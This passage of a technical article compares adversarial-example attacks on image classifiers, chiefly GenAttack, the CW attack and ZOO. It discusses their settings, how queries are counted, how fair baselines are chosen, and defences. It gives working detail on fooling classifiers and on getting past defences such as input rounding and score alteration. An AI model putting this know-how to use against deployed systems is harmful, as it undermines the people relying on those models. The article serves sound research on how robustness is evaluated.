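The algorithm printed in the GenAttack paper and the code support only targeted attacks. An untargeted attack requires changing both the fitness function and the test for success.

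### The changes for ImageNet

Genetic algorithms usually need a large population to explore a space as large as that of Inception v3 input images, which have 268,203 values each, but evaluating each member takes a query. Alzantot and colleagues kept the population below ten and changed how the algorithm searches.

GenAttack defines the noise on a grid of 96 by 96 points with three colour channels, which has 27,648 values. It enlarges this grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel's noise to a weighted average of the nearest grid points. There is one grid point for about every ten pixels, so a single mutation shifts a patch of neighbouring pixels together.

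They also let the mutation probability and range shrink when the search stalls:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ)

Here k is the number of plateaus so far, where a plateau is 100 consecutive generations in which the elite's fitness doesn't improve. With ε = 0.05, a single mutation changes a grid value by at most 0.02 at first and 0.0075 at the end, or about 5 and 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

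The code again differs from the description. It measures progress by the gap between the target probability and the highest probability, and waits 300 generations instead of 100 while that gap is at least 0.4. In the first ten generations, it mutates every value on the grid.

The mutation probability ρ reaches its minimum of 0.1 after 16 plateaus, or at least 1,600 generations without progress. The median successful run lasted only about 2,200 generations in total, so most runs probably ended while ρ was still well above the minimum.

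Together, the changes reduced the median number of queries on Inception v3 from 97,493 to 11,081, a factor of 8.8. The attack succeeded on all 100 images both with and without them. Alzantot gives a single example in the code's README, in which the attack causes an image of a squirrel to be classified as a parking meter. This took 74,171 queries without the changes and 11,696 with them.

The paper's table has no row with only one of the changes, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Part of the gain may come from replacing a mutation rate that was too low. The early version of the paper reports the same median of 97,493 for a fixed ρ of 0.0001, so the number probably comes from the same run. At that rate, mutation alters only about 27 of the 268,203 values in each child, whereas the version with both changes starts by altering at least half of the grid. Alzantot's README uses 0.005,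 a rate 50 times higher, for the version without the changes.

### Settings

The settings in the paper and in the README's example commands differ for the two smaller datasets:

| Setting | Paper, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | README, MNIST | README, CIFAR-10 | Paper, ImageNet with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mutation probability ρ | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.5, falling to 0.1 |
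| Mutation range α | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4, falling to 0.15 |
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.3 and 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Query limit | 100,000 | about 30,000 | about 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

In a paper, "GenAttack with default settings" could mean any of these. The script's defaults differ from all of them, with ρ = 0.005, α = 0.20 and ε = 0.10.

The script limits the number of generations rather than the number of queries. With a population of six, each generation uses about five queries, so the paper's limits of 100,000 and 1,000,000 queries correspond to about 20,000 and 200,000 generations. The README's ImageNet command with both changes stops after 100,000 generations, or about 500,000 queries.

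To choose the population size, Alzantot and colleagues ran the attack on 20 images with several sizes. Larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries in each, and they settled on six as a reasonable balance. Going from six members to twelve raises the number of new queries per generation from 5 to 11, so it saves queries only if the number of generations falls by more than 54%. However, a GPU can evaluate twelve small images in little more time than six, so a larger population may be faster for someone testing their own model, even if it uses more queries.

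In the GenAttack paper's comparison of mutation rates, a decaying rate needed fewer queries than the fixed rates tested. But the paper's MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments use a fixed rate, so those results may understate what the attack can do.

### From queries to generations

The elite passes unchanged into the next generation, so an implementation can store its score instead of querying it again. The original GenAttack code does evaluate it again but doesn't count the repeat. With a population of N, it counts g generations as (N − 1)g + 1 queries, or 5g + 1 for N = 6. An implementation that counts every member would report 6g. The table converts the published medians under both rules. These medians cover only images on which the attack succeeded.

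| Experiment | Median queries | Generations at 5 queries each | Generations at 6 queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 996 | 199 | 166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 804 | 161 | 134 |
| ImageNet, neither change | 97,493 | 19,498 | 16,249 |
| ImageNet, both changes | 11,081 | 2,216 | 1,847 |

The paper may not count queries by the same rule throughout. The 11,081 queries for ImageNet fit the code's rule (5 × 2,216 + 1). The 804 queries for CIFAR-10 don't, but 804 and 996 are both multiples of 6, which suggests that Alzantot and colleagues counted every member of the population in those experiments. The two rules differ by about 20%, so if a new attack needs 15% fewer queries than a published GenAttack figure, the difference might come from the counting method.

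The number of generations also determines the running time, because each generation needs the scores of the previous one. The early version of the paper reports that, without the changes, an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti took a mean of 0.51 hours per ImageNet image, or about 51 hours for the 100 images. With a ninth of the queries, the same card would probably need three or four minutes per image.

### Available implementations

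The authors' code is the safest choice for a baseline, and it includes both ImageNet changes as options. However, it is old and requires TensorFlow 1.13.1. Its main file is called *genattack_tf2.py*, but the code relies on modules that TensorFlow 2 removed. It was last updated in March 2023, according to the repository index ecosyste.ms.

The run script also has some traps:

- The README's CIFAR-10 command gives the model name as "cifar10", but the script accepts only "cifar" and otherwise stops with an error.
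- The script adds one to any target class the user requests. This is right for the ImageNet model, which has an extra class at the start of its list, but on MNIST a request for the digit 3 produces an attack towards 4. A request for class 0 produces a random target.
- The attack needs probabilities, while Carlini's script for the CW attack needs logits. A comparison that runs both on one network has to provide its output in both forms. If GenAttack receives logits, it takes logarithms of negative numbers and the fitness becomes undefined.

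The documentation for Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, lists the CW attack but not GenAttack. Foolbox does seem to include a version of GenAttack, since release 3.1.0 fixed bugs in it, but users have to read the source code to find out whether that version has the reduced grid and the decaying mutation rate.

MindArmour, Huawei's security library for machine learning, includes another version. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019) offers the decaying mutation rate as an option but has no reduced grid. It uses the softmax probabilities for crossover, as the original GenAttack code does, and counts every population member as a query. But it differs from GenAttack in ways that make it a poor baseline.

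The most serious problem is that this version doesn't enforce the perturbation limit. It clips the initial noise to the limit, but after adding mutations it only keeps pixels within their valid range. At the default settings, about a quarter of the pixels start exactly at the limit of 0.15, and an upward mutation pushes any of them past it unless the pixel is already close to white. The reported success rate is valid for the stated limit only if the experimenter measures every returned image and discards those that exceed it.

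Its fitness function also omits the logarithms, using the target probability minus the sum of the other probabilities. Early in a targeted attack, one member of the population might have a target probability of 0.000002 and another 0.000001. With logarithms and τ = 0.3, the first is about ten times as likely to become a parent, but without them the two are practically equally likely, so the search begins with almost no selection. If the user turns on the decaying mutation rate, the plateau counter carries over from one image to the next, so the results depend on the order of the images.

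Another implementation, *GenAttackMCS2018* by maremun, was modified for a competition at the Machines Can See 2018 summit. The competition's model returned descriptors (lists of numbers that describe an image) instead of class probabilities, so the attack minimises the squared difference between descriptors. Using it as a baseline for classifiers would require restoring GenAttack's original objective.

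## Choosing what each baseline is for

Published comparisons use the two attacks for different purposes. Carlini and Wagner proposed the CW attack for testing defences, not for ranking attacks, and comparisons usually include it as a white-box reference to show what an attacker with full access can achieve. GenAttack is usually a competitor, either among score-based attacks or as the standard genetic algorithm that a newer one must outperform.

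Five papers show how much the practice varies:

- Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021), in *BreakingBED*, use both attacks to test neural networks that they compressed to run on small devices.
- Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, propose a genetic algorithm of that name and compare it with the CW attack but not with GenAttack.
- Agarwal and Pope, in *GenGradAttack* (2024), add estimated gradients to GenAttack and compare the result with both attacks.
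- Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, propose DAEGEN, which looks for images on which two models disagree. They cite both attacks but run neither.
- Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, propose a defence that alters a model's scores. They also cite both attacks, but they test only with Square Attack, a random search.

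| Under study | Access | Goal | Distance | CW attack | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed networks | white-box and score-based | mostly loss of accuracy | depends on the attack | run without a perturbation limit | run with a limit |
| POBA-GA | score-based | mostly untargeted | L2 | white-box reference | not run |
| GenGradAttack | score-based | targeted | L-infinity | white-box reference | main competitor |
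| DAEGEN | score-based, two models | disagreement between models | L2 | not run | not run |
| Dashed Line Defense | score-based | untargeted | mostly L-infinity | not run | not run |

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same access, the same goal, the same distance measure, and the same models and images.

### Same access

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so losing to the CW attack doesn't count against a score-based attack, and coming close is a good result. A score-based attack should beat a hard-label baseline, so losing to one is a bad sign.

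*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compares targeted attacks on a model that returns only its top class and that class's score. The paper's adapted version of Square Attack did better than NES, the established attack for this setting. But SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the score, did better still at most query counts. Baselines with less access are therefore worth including, because a new attack can lose to them.

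In the main part of the study, Suya and colleagues classified 164 black-box attacks from 2014 to 2023 by whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt, by how much the model returns (a label, the top few scores or all of them), and by the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. They also noted which attacks use surrogates, which are similar models that the attacker holds and can compute gradients on. GenAttack needs all the scores but no data or surrogates.

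Suya and colleagues found that researchers often compare a new attack with baselines that assume less access, and they tested how much this can matter. They used ODS-RGF, an attack by Tashiro and colleagues that uses the gradients of surrogate models to decide which changes to try. Tashiro and colleagues had compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a hybrid that gives Square Attack the same four surrogates. The hybrid first makes adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the target model, then runs Square Attack only on the images where this failed.

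| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid Square Attack | yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack alone, but more than ten times as many as the hybrid. Its advantage therefore came from having surrogates, not from how it used them. The hybrid's average was so low because the surrogates' examples worked on most images. If the remaining images were of average difficulty, Square Attack had to run on only about 5% of all images. The experiment was preliminary and covered a single setting, but the idea behind the hybrid was older than ODS-RGF, so it was available as a baseline.

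GenAttack would be just as easy to adapt. An experimenter could replace the random noise in its first population with adversarial examples from the surrogates, clipped to the perturbation limit. A new attack that uses surrogates should have to beat that version.

Adding a missing baseline doesn't always change the result. Suya and colleagues also reran BayesOpt, a hard-label attack whose original evaluation left out RayS, which had been published a year earlier at the same conference. BayesOpt still had a higher success rate than RayS at low query counts, as its inventors had claimed. But when the model returned all its scores, the version of BayesOpt for that setting needed more queries and more time than Square Attack.

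### Same goal

Untargeted attacks on ordinary models can be very easy. In Suya and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, Square Attack's first query, which is random noise, fooled the model on about 35% of images. A targeted attack has almost no chance of hitting one particular class out of 1,000 with random noise.

Comparing query counts from attacks with different goals can mislead a reader, as with POBA-GA and GenAttack. Chen and colleagues report that POBA-GA first fools Inception v3 after an average of 471 queries, while GenAttack's published median on the same network is 11,081. POBA-GA's figure is for untargeted attacks and GenAttack's is for random target classes, so the roughly 24-fold difference is not a fair measure of their relative efficiency. When Chen and colleagues tried targeted attacks on 50 images, POBA-GA's success rate on Inception v3 fell from 95% to 80%, but they don't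 report how many queries those attacks took. Without a run of GenAttack under the same goal, the paper gives no evidence that the newer genetic algorithm is more efficient.

The goal can even change which model looks more robust in a single experiment. Vemparala and colleagues ran GenAttack on two versions of the ImageNet network ResNet18, an ordinary one and a binarised one called XNOR-Net, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The results after 200 generations, with an L-infinity limit of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, were:

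| Network | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after | Target class reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 69.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| XNOR-Net | 49.1% | 13.1% | 0.64% |

XNOR-Net looks more than 20 times as robust as the ordinary network when judged by targeted success, but it keeps 27% of its original accuracy, barely more than the ordinary network's 24%. Vemparala and colleagues conclude that binarised networks resist GenAttack better. Their CIFAR-10 results support this for accuracy too, but their results for these two ImageNet networks support it only for targeted attacks.

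DAEGEN looks for inputs on which two models give different answers, whereas its baselines, SimBA and TREMBA, are black-box attacks on a single model. To compare them, Matos Júnior and colleagues ran each baseline on one model and counted a success if a second model then gave a different answer. DAEGEN succeeded in 99.2% of cases, SimBA in 73.1% and TREMBA in 76.9%.

Under this rule, an image that fools both models in the same way counts as a failure, although most researchers would consider it an especially good adversarial example. The rule penalizes TREMBA most because TREMBA looks for changes that work on several models. Its two lowest success rates, 44.5% and 48.6%, came from VGG16 and VGG19, two closely related networks. SimBA also needed fewer queries than DAEGEN (559 against 950) and had lower L2 distortion (3.1 against 5.9). The results support DAEGEN as a way to find disagreements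 between models, but not as a better attack in general.

Matos Júnior and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines were not made for this task. A fairer test would adapt SimBA, the CW attack and GenAttack to query both models and search directly for a disagreement.

### Same distance

An L2 attack can fail an L-infinity test even when a solution exists within the limit. In the two-pixel example, the CW attack, which was built for L2, found a solution with an L-infinity size of 0.32, so it counts as a failure at a limit of 0.3. GenAttack, which was built for L-infinity, found the solution (−0.30, −0.29) within that limit, but that solution is worse in L2, with a length of 0.417 compared with 0.4 for the CW attack's.

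On real images the difference can be much larger. GenAttack's limit of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 distortion of up to 2.8, compared with the CW attack's average of 0.33 for random targets.

The table in the GenAttack paper has the opposite problem. Alzantot and colleagues describe the CW attack as an L2 attack, but list its 100% success rates under L-infinity limits of 0.3 and 0.05. They call the distortions equivalent without explaining how they held the CW attack to these limits. If they didn't apply the limits, the 100% only means that the attack fooled the model at some distance, and the 3.5-point gap on CIFAR-10 overstates what GenAttack loses by working without gradients. The L-infinity version of the CW attack would be a better reference for an L-infinity comparison.

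Vemparala and colleagues call the CW attack the strongest of the six attacks they ran, based on how far each lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks. But they limited GenAttack to changes of 8 or 12 out of 255 and to at most 200 generations. For the CW attack, they varied the weight on the misclassification term and the number of iterations, and set no limit on distortion. The results therefore show that none of the compressed networks can withstand an unlimited white-box attack, but not that the CW attack is stronger than GenAttack at equal distortion.

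Chen and colleagues use the same distance, L2, for both POBA-GA and the CW attack. They describe POBA-GA as comparable to white-box attacks. This is fair for the success rate, which is at least 95% on every model for POBA-GA and at least 99% for the CW attack, but not for the distortions.

| Model | CW attack | POBA-GA | Ratio as reported | Ratio of L2 distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0031 | 0.0030 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
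| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000069 | 0.000068 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| VGG19 | 0.00000057 | 0.000015 | 26 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.00000022 | 0.000014 | 64 | 8.0 |
| Inception v3 | 0.000000076 | 0.000017 | 224 | 15 |

The last column assumes that Chen and colleagues' "per-pixel L2" is the average squared change per pixel value. The CIFAR-10 result fits this reading. Each image has 3,072 values, so the CW attack's figure corresponds to a distance of √(0.0000069 × 3,072) = 0.15, close to the 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner report for the easiest target class. Without the square root, the distance would be only 0.02.

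Even on this more generous reading, POBA-GA's changes are 3 to 15 times as large as the CW attack's, except on MNIST. In Chen and colleagues' table for CIFAR-10, three of the four white-box attacks have a lower distortion than POBA-GA, although they write that POBA-GA perturbs these images less than most white-box attacks do.

### Same models and images

GenGradAttack and GenAttack have the same access to the model, the same goal and the same distance measure. Agarwal and Pope report that GenGradAttack lowers the median number of queries from GenAttack's 996 to 556 on MNIST and from 11,201 to 7,254 on Inception v3.

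Agarwal and Pope probably took at least some of their GenAttack figures from the original GenAttack paper, which reports the same median of 996 and the same 97,493 for the version without the ImageNet changes. GenAttack is random, so a new run would be very unlikely to reproduce both numbers. If the figures were copied, GenAttack and GenGradAttack were tested on different images and target classes, which weakens the comparison. Agarwal and Pope also give two success rates for GenAttack on MNIST, 100% in the abstract and 94.25% in the table, and GenGradAttack's rate of 95.06% falls between them.

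The algorithm as printed also has a problem. It adjusts each child using the estimated gradient, but then applies the mutation to the unadjusted child, so the gradient step has no effect and the algorithm is just ordinary GenAttack. The code may be different. If it does use the gradients, the reported query counts are hard to explain, because a full estimate on MNIST by Agarwal and Pope's method takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries, nearly three times the reported median for a whole attack.

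Rerunning the baseline on the same images avoids most of these doubts, but the model also has to be hard enough to attack. In the GenAttack paper, the CW attack and GenAttack both succeed on 100% of MNIST images, so no newer attack could have a higher success rate. Suya and colleagues recommend testing with targeted attacks, tight perturbation limits and models trained to resist attacks. They tested transfer attacks, which craft images on surrogate models without querying the target. Almost every attack succeeded nearly every time against ordinary models, but against a model trained on adversarial examples, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

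### Models that hide their gradients

Some defences make the CW attack fail without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the image is passed to the two-pixel model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the CW attack stays at the original image (0.6, 0.7) for every value of c.

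Yet the model is still easy to fool. Lowering both pixels by slightly more than 0.25 makes them round to (0.3, 0.4), where the margin is −0.1. This change has an L2 length of about 0.354, compared with the 0.4 needed without the defence, so the rounding has made the model slightly less robust even though it has made the attack useless.

The standard fix comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). As Alzantot and colleagues describe it, the attack applies the transformation when computing the model's output, but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. This works because a defence that should keep ordinary images recognisable can't change them much, so the gradient at the transformed image is still a good guide. In the example, the fix restores the gradient (3, 4), and moving in the opposite direction fools the model once the distance reaches about 0.417. If the defence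 makes random changes, the attack can also average the gradient over many random draws.

The unmodified CW attack has no information to work with on a model that hides its gradients, so even random guessing might beat it. A new attack's result matters only against the CW attack with the fix. Hidden gradients were common when GenAttack appeared. Athalye and colleagues found them in seven of nine defences that claimed white-box robustness at a major 2018 conference.

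Running both attacks is still useful when testing a defence. The CW attack has more access to the model than GenAttack, so if only GenAttack succeeds, the defence is most likely hiding the model's gradients.

The choice of white-box attack also matters. In Vemparala and colleagues' tests, networks trained by distillation held up fairly well against three other white-box attacks but not against the CW attack, for the same reason as with defensive distillation.

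### GenAttack on defended models

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on four defences. Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made using other models to the training data. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixels to fewer levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimisation drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest.

| Dataset | Defence | L-infinity limit | Success rate | Queries |
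|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 | bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| CIFAR-10 | total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| ImageNet | none | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet | ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |
| ImageNet | bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
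| ImageNet | JPEG compression | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

These results are good evidence that GenAttack doesn't need usable gradients. ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes to single pixels, succeeded on only 8% of ImageNet images with bit-depth reduction and on none with JPEG compression. Rounding probably erases most of those small changes, while GenAttack's mutations are often large enough to survive it.

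The results are not evidence that GenAttack is better than the CW attack. The CW attack succeeded on 100% of images against the model with ensemble adversarial training, so it could still use the model's gradients despite that defence. For the image transformations, Alzantot and colleagues give no numbers for the CW attack. They write that it can't succeed without the fix but would have a high success rate with it. They correctly object that a black-box attacker can't apply the fix, but a comparison that gives the CW attack the model's weights can reasonably allow the fix too.

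Some of the figures also make GenAttack look better than it should. The limit for JPEG compression and total variance minimisation is 0.15, three times as loose as the one for the undefended models. Alzantot and colleagues give no undefended results at 0.15, so the table can't show how much harder these two defences make an attack.

Total variance minimisation is the hardest case because the model's output for the same image varies. GenAttack averaged the fitness over 32 queries for each member of the population, so its query total is high. An attack counted as successful if the model returned the target class three times in a row. An image that gets the target class only half the time has a 12.5% chance of passing this test, and the attack will probably pass eventually if it can try again in later generations. A stricter evaluation would classify each returned image many more times after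 the attack has ended. Without retraining, the defence also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40%, so few people would use it in this form.

Defences can mislead score-based attacks too. Fu and colleagues tested AAA-linear, an earlier defence that alters the scores so that progress towards a wrong class often looks like a step backwards. With at most 2,500 queries per image, the standard Square Attack left an undefended WideResNet-50 with 1.6% accuracy and one defended by AAA-linear with 73.4%. Fu and colleagues then made the attack reverse direction whenever it stopped improving, which lowered accuracy with AAA-linear to 22.2%. Their own defence kept accuracy at 60.9% or more against all four versions of Square Attack that they tried.

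They used only Square Attack because Zheng and colleagues' benchmark had ranked it as the strongest score-based attack, and because two alternatives were too weak in early trials to give meaningful results. This was reasonable, since adapting one strong attack was more informative than adding several weak ones. GenAttack would need a similar adaptation because its fitness function relies on the altered scores. The CW attack would not test this defence, because an attacker with the weights can attack the underlying network directly and the defence never changes the predicted class. Fu and colleagues point out that the defence also gives no protection against hard-label attacks, because it leaves the predicted class unchanged.

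## Counting queries and setting equal limits

Even when two attacks have the same access, goal and distance, comparing them is fair only if both have the same resource limit. Setting that limit requires a common unit, which the CW attack and GenAttack don't have.

### What one unit costs

Each gradient step of the CW attack takes two propagations, a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient. When Carlini and Wagner compared objective functions, they ran 20 search steps for c with 10,000 iterations each. That makes 200,000 gradient steps, or about 400,000 propagations, per image. Finding the easiest of nine wrong classes takes nine such runs, or about 3.6 million propagations, and random restarts multiply the total.

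Counting gradient steps instead of propagations can understate how much computation an attack uses. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of the CW attack that compute the gradients of the margin's two logits separately, so each step takes one forward and two backward passes. With 400,000 propagations, such an implementation completes about 133,000 steps.

For GenAttack, each population member requires one query per generation, except the elite if the implementation stores its score. Sending the whole population to the model in one batch still counts as one query per member.

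It is safest to put the counter around the model rather than inside the attack. Cinà and colleagues wrap the model in an object that counts every forward and backward pass, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial image found so far, all without changing the attack's code. For GenAttack, the wrapper has to count images rather than calls to the model. It will also count the elite's repeat evaluations, which the original code leaves out of its count.

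### When propagations and queries are comparable

A query is a forward pass, which takes roughly as long as a backward pass, so someone testing their own model can compare the two attacks by GPU time. By this measure, a full CW run takes about 400 times as much computation as GenAttack's median of 996 queries on MNIST. But the CW run searches for the smallest change, while GenAttack stops at its first success. A fixed-limit white-box attack that also stops at its first success would be a fairer reference for comparing computation.

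Gradient steps and queries are not comparable measures of what an attacker needs from someone else's model. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel value at once, while an attacker who can only query the model has to estimate each derivative from changes in the scores. At two queries per pixel value, estimating one full gradient of Inception v3 takes 536,406 queries. Doing this for each of the CW attack's 200,000 steps would take about 107 billion.

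Listing 400,000 for the CW attack and 11,081 for GenAttack in one column would therefore greatly understate how much more information the CW attack gets from the model, so Alzantot and colleagues were right to put a dash in the CW attack's query column.

A comparison table also needs a separate column for computation on the attacker's own machine. An attack that computes gradients on surrogate models runs propagations but makes no queries until it contacts the target.

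### The ZOO attack

ZOO is a version of the CW attack that estimates its gradients from queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, replaced the logits with the logarithms of the probabilities, which leaves the margin between two classes unchanged. They then estimated the derivative for pixel value i as:

gᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the function to minimise, eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. In the two-pixel model, raising and lowering the first pixel by h gives margins of 2.0003 and 1.9997. The estimate is 0.0006 / 0.0002 = 3, which equals the true derivative.

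Estimating the full gradient would take too many queries, so each iteration of ZOO picks 128 pixel values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their gradients and updates only those values with Adam. For large images, ZOO searches for the noise on a smaller grid and enlarges it, as GenAttack does. It can also switch to finer grids during the search and pick values more often from regions where the noise has changed most.

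ZOO's results were close to those of the CW attack. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on 96.8% of attempts with a mean L2 distortion of 0.40, compared with 100% and 0.38 for the CW attack. On MNIST, it succeeded on 98.9% with a mean distortion of 1.99, compared with 100% and 2.01.

However, ZOO needed a very large number of queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to nine search steps for c, with 1,000 iterations each on CIFAR-10. Without early stopping, each attack would use 9 × 1,000 × 256 = 2,304,000 queries. They demonstrated a targeted attack on Inception v3 with a single, deliberately difficult image, a bagel that the network had to classify as a grand piano. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

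### ZOO against GenAttack

Alzantot and colleagues ran both attacks with random target classes on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 100 from ImageNet. The CW attack succeeded on every image. Each median below covers only the images on which that attack succeeded.

| Dataset | ZOO success rate | ZOO median queries | GenAttack success rate | GenAttack median queries | GenAttack query limit |
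|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 | 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 | 100,000 |
| ImageNet | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 | 1,000,000 |

ZOO's median query counts are about 2,100, 2,600 and 240 times GenAttack's. They are also far above GenAttack's query limits, so the two attacks did not run under the same limit.

ZOO's median query counts put an upper bound on its success rate under an equal limit. ZOO succeeded on 18 ImageNet images, and its median, halfway between the ninth and tenth lowest query counts, is above GenAttack's limit of 1,000,000. At most nine of the 18 successes can therefore fall within that limit. At that limit, GenAttack succeeds on 100% of the images and ZOO on at most 9%. By the same reasoning, a limit of 100,000 queries would reduce ZOO's success rate to at most 49% on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10.

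The unequal limits thus inflated ZOO's success rates. Its query counts, however, probably make it look less efficient than it is, at least on the small images. The CIFAR-10 median is 90% of the 2,304,000 queries in a full run, which suggests that it includes many queries made after the first success.

In *AutoZOOM*, which proposes a successor to ZOO that needs fewer queries, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) reran ZOO on the same three networks and counted queries only up to the first success. They also used a reduced grid for all three datasets and tried several starting weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

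| Dataset | ZOO success rate | Mean queries to first success | Compared with GenAttack's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 13,325 to 35,738 | 13 to 36 times as many |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 10,015 to 25,538 | 12 to 32 times as many |
| ImageNet | 76% | 2,226,405 | 201 times as many |

The last column compares means with medians on different images, so only the rough size of the ratios matters. GenAttack's advantage on the small datasets falls from a factor of more than 2,000 to a few dozen at most, while on ImageNet it barely changes. GenAttack still needs far fewer queries than ZOO, but the two largest advantages reported for it don't hold up.

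ZOO's success rate on ImageNet also changed, from 18 of 100 images in the GenAttack paper to 38 of 50 in Tu and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments attacked Inception v3 with random target classes, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. Tu and colleagues let ZOO run for 20,000 iterations, or about 5.1 million queries per image, and adjusted the weight on misclassification during the run. The 18% therefore probably reflects how ZOO was configured as much as the attack itself.

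### Taking the perturbation limit from an L2 attack

GenAttack also needs a perturbation limit. Alzantot and colleagues used the mean L-infinity distortion of ZOO's successful images, which gave 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets. This favours GenAttack because ZOO minimises L2 distortion, not the largest single change. An L2 attack usually changes a few important pixels a lot and the others very little, whereas GenAttack can change every pixel by the full limit.

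In the two-pixel example, the smallest L2 change is (−0.24, −0.32), so this method would set GenAttack's limit to 0.32, although changing both pixels by 0.286 would have been enough. The set of solutions within 0.32 is 5.8 times as large as the set within 0.3, so a random search should find one much sooner at the larger limit. GenAttack's CIFAR-10 limit allows an L2 distortion of up to 2.8, about seven times the mean that Chen, Zhang and colleagues report for ZOO.

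The method can also favour ZOO, because some of its images must lie above the mean and would count as failures if ZOO had the same limit as GenAttack. On ImageNet, the mean is unreliable because it comes from only 18 images, presumably among the easier ones.

It is better to choose the limit before running either attack, apply it to both and use a baseline with the same distance measure. NES, which estimates gradients from random changes to the whole image, has an L-infinity version, so it would have been a more suitable baseline than ZOO. If the limit is debatable, the experimenter can repeat the comparison at two or three limits.

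### Why a median over successes misleads

A median over successes favours an attack that solves only easy images. Suppose two attacks run on the same ten images with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 300 | 600 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 5 | 1,000 | fails |
| 6 | 2,000 | fails |
| 7 | 3,000 | fails |
| 8 | 4,000 | fails |
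| 9 | 6,000 | fails |
| 10 | 8,000 | fails |

Attack B is worse on every image. It needs twice as many queries on the four that it solves and fails on the rest. Yet its median over successes is 500, compared with 1,500 for A, because A's median includes the difficult images. Other ways of summarising the same results put A ahead:

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Median over own successes | 1,500 | 500 |
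| Median over images both solved | 250 | 500 |
| Mean, with each failure counted as 10,000 | 2,500 | 6,200 |
| Median, with each failure counted as 10,000 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

This happens in real comparisons too. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) compared NES with their own method, Bandits, in untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. Bandits improves on NES by reusing earlier gradient estimates, since the gradients at successive steps are very similar. A second version also uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels. The L-infinity results are below. The last column is calculated from the failure rates and the means over successes.

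| Attack | Failure rate | Mean over own successes | Mean over NES's successes | Mean, with failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| Bandits, both improvements | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,526 |

On average, the simpler version of Bandits needs slightly more queries for the images it solves than NES needs for its own. On the images that NES solved, however, Bandits needs 30% fewer. Its overall mean is higher only because it also solves harder images. If it solved every image that NES did, it needed about 5,900 queries on average for the images that NES failed to solve. Ilyas and colleagues were right to publish both means and the failure rates.

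The same bias favored ZOO in the GenAttack paper. ZOO's median query count on ImageNet covers only the 18 images it attacked successfully, while GenAttack's covers all 100. On those 18 images, GenAttack's median was probably below 11,081, its median for all 100.

Each remedy has a weakness. The median over images that both attacks solved leaves out the hard images, and with more than two attacks in a table, one weak attack can shrink the shared set to almost nothing. Counting failures at the limit gives a mean that depends on the limit. With a limit of 100,000 and the same six failures, attack B's mean would rise from 6,200 to 60,200. The median over all images is more stable, but if an attack fails on more than half of them, we know only that the median exceeds the limit. These numbers should therefore always appear next to the success rate.

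### Success against queries

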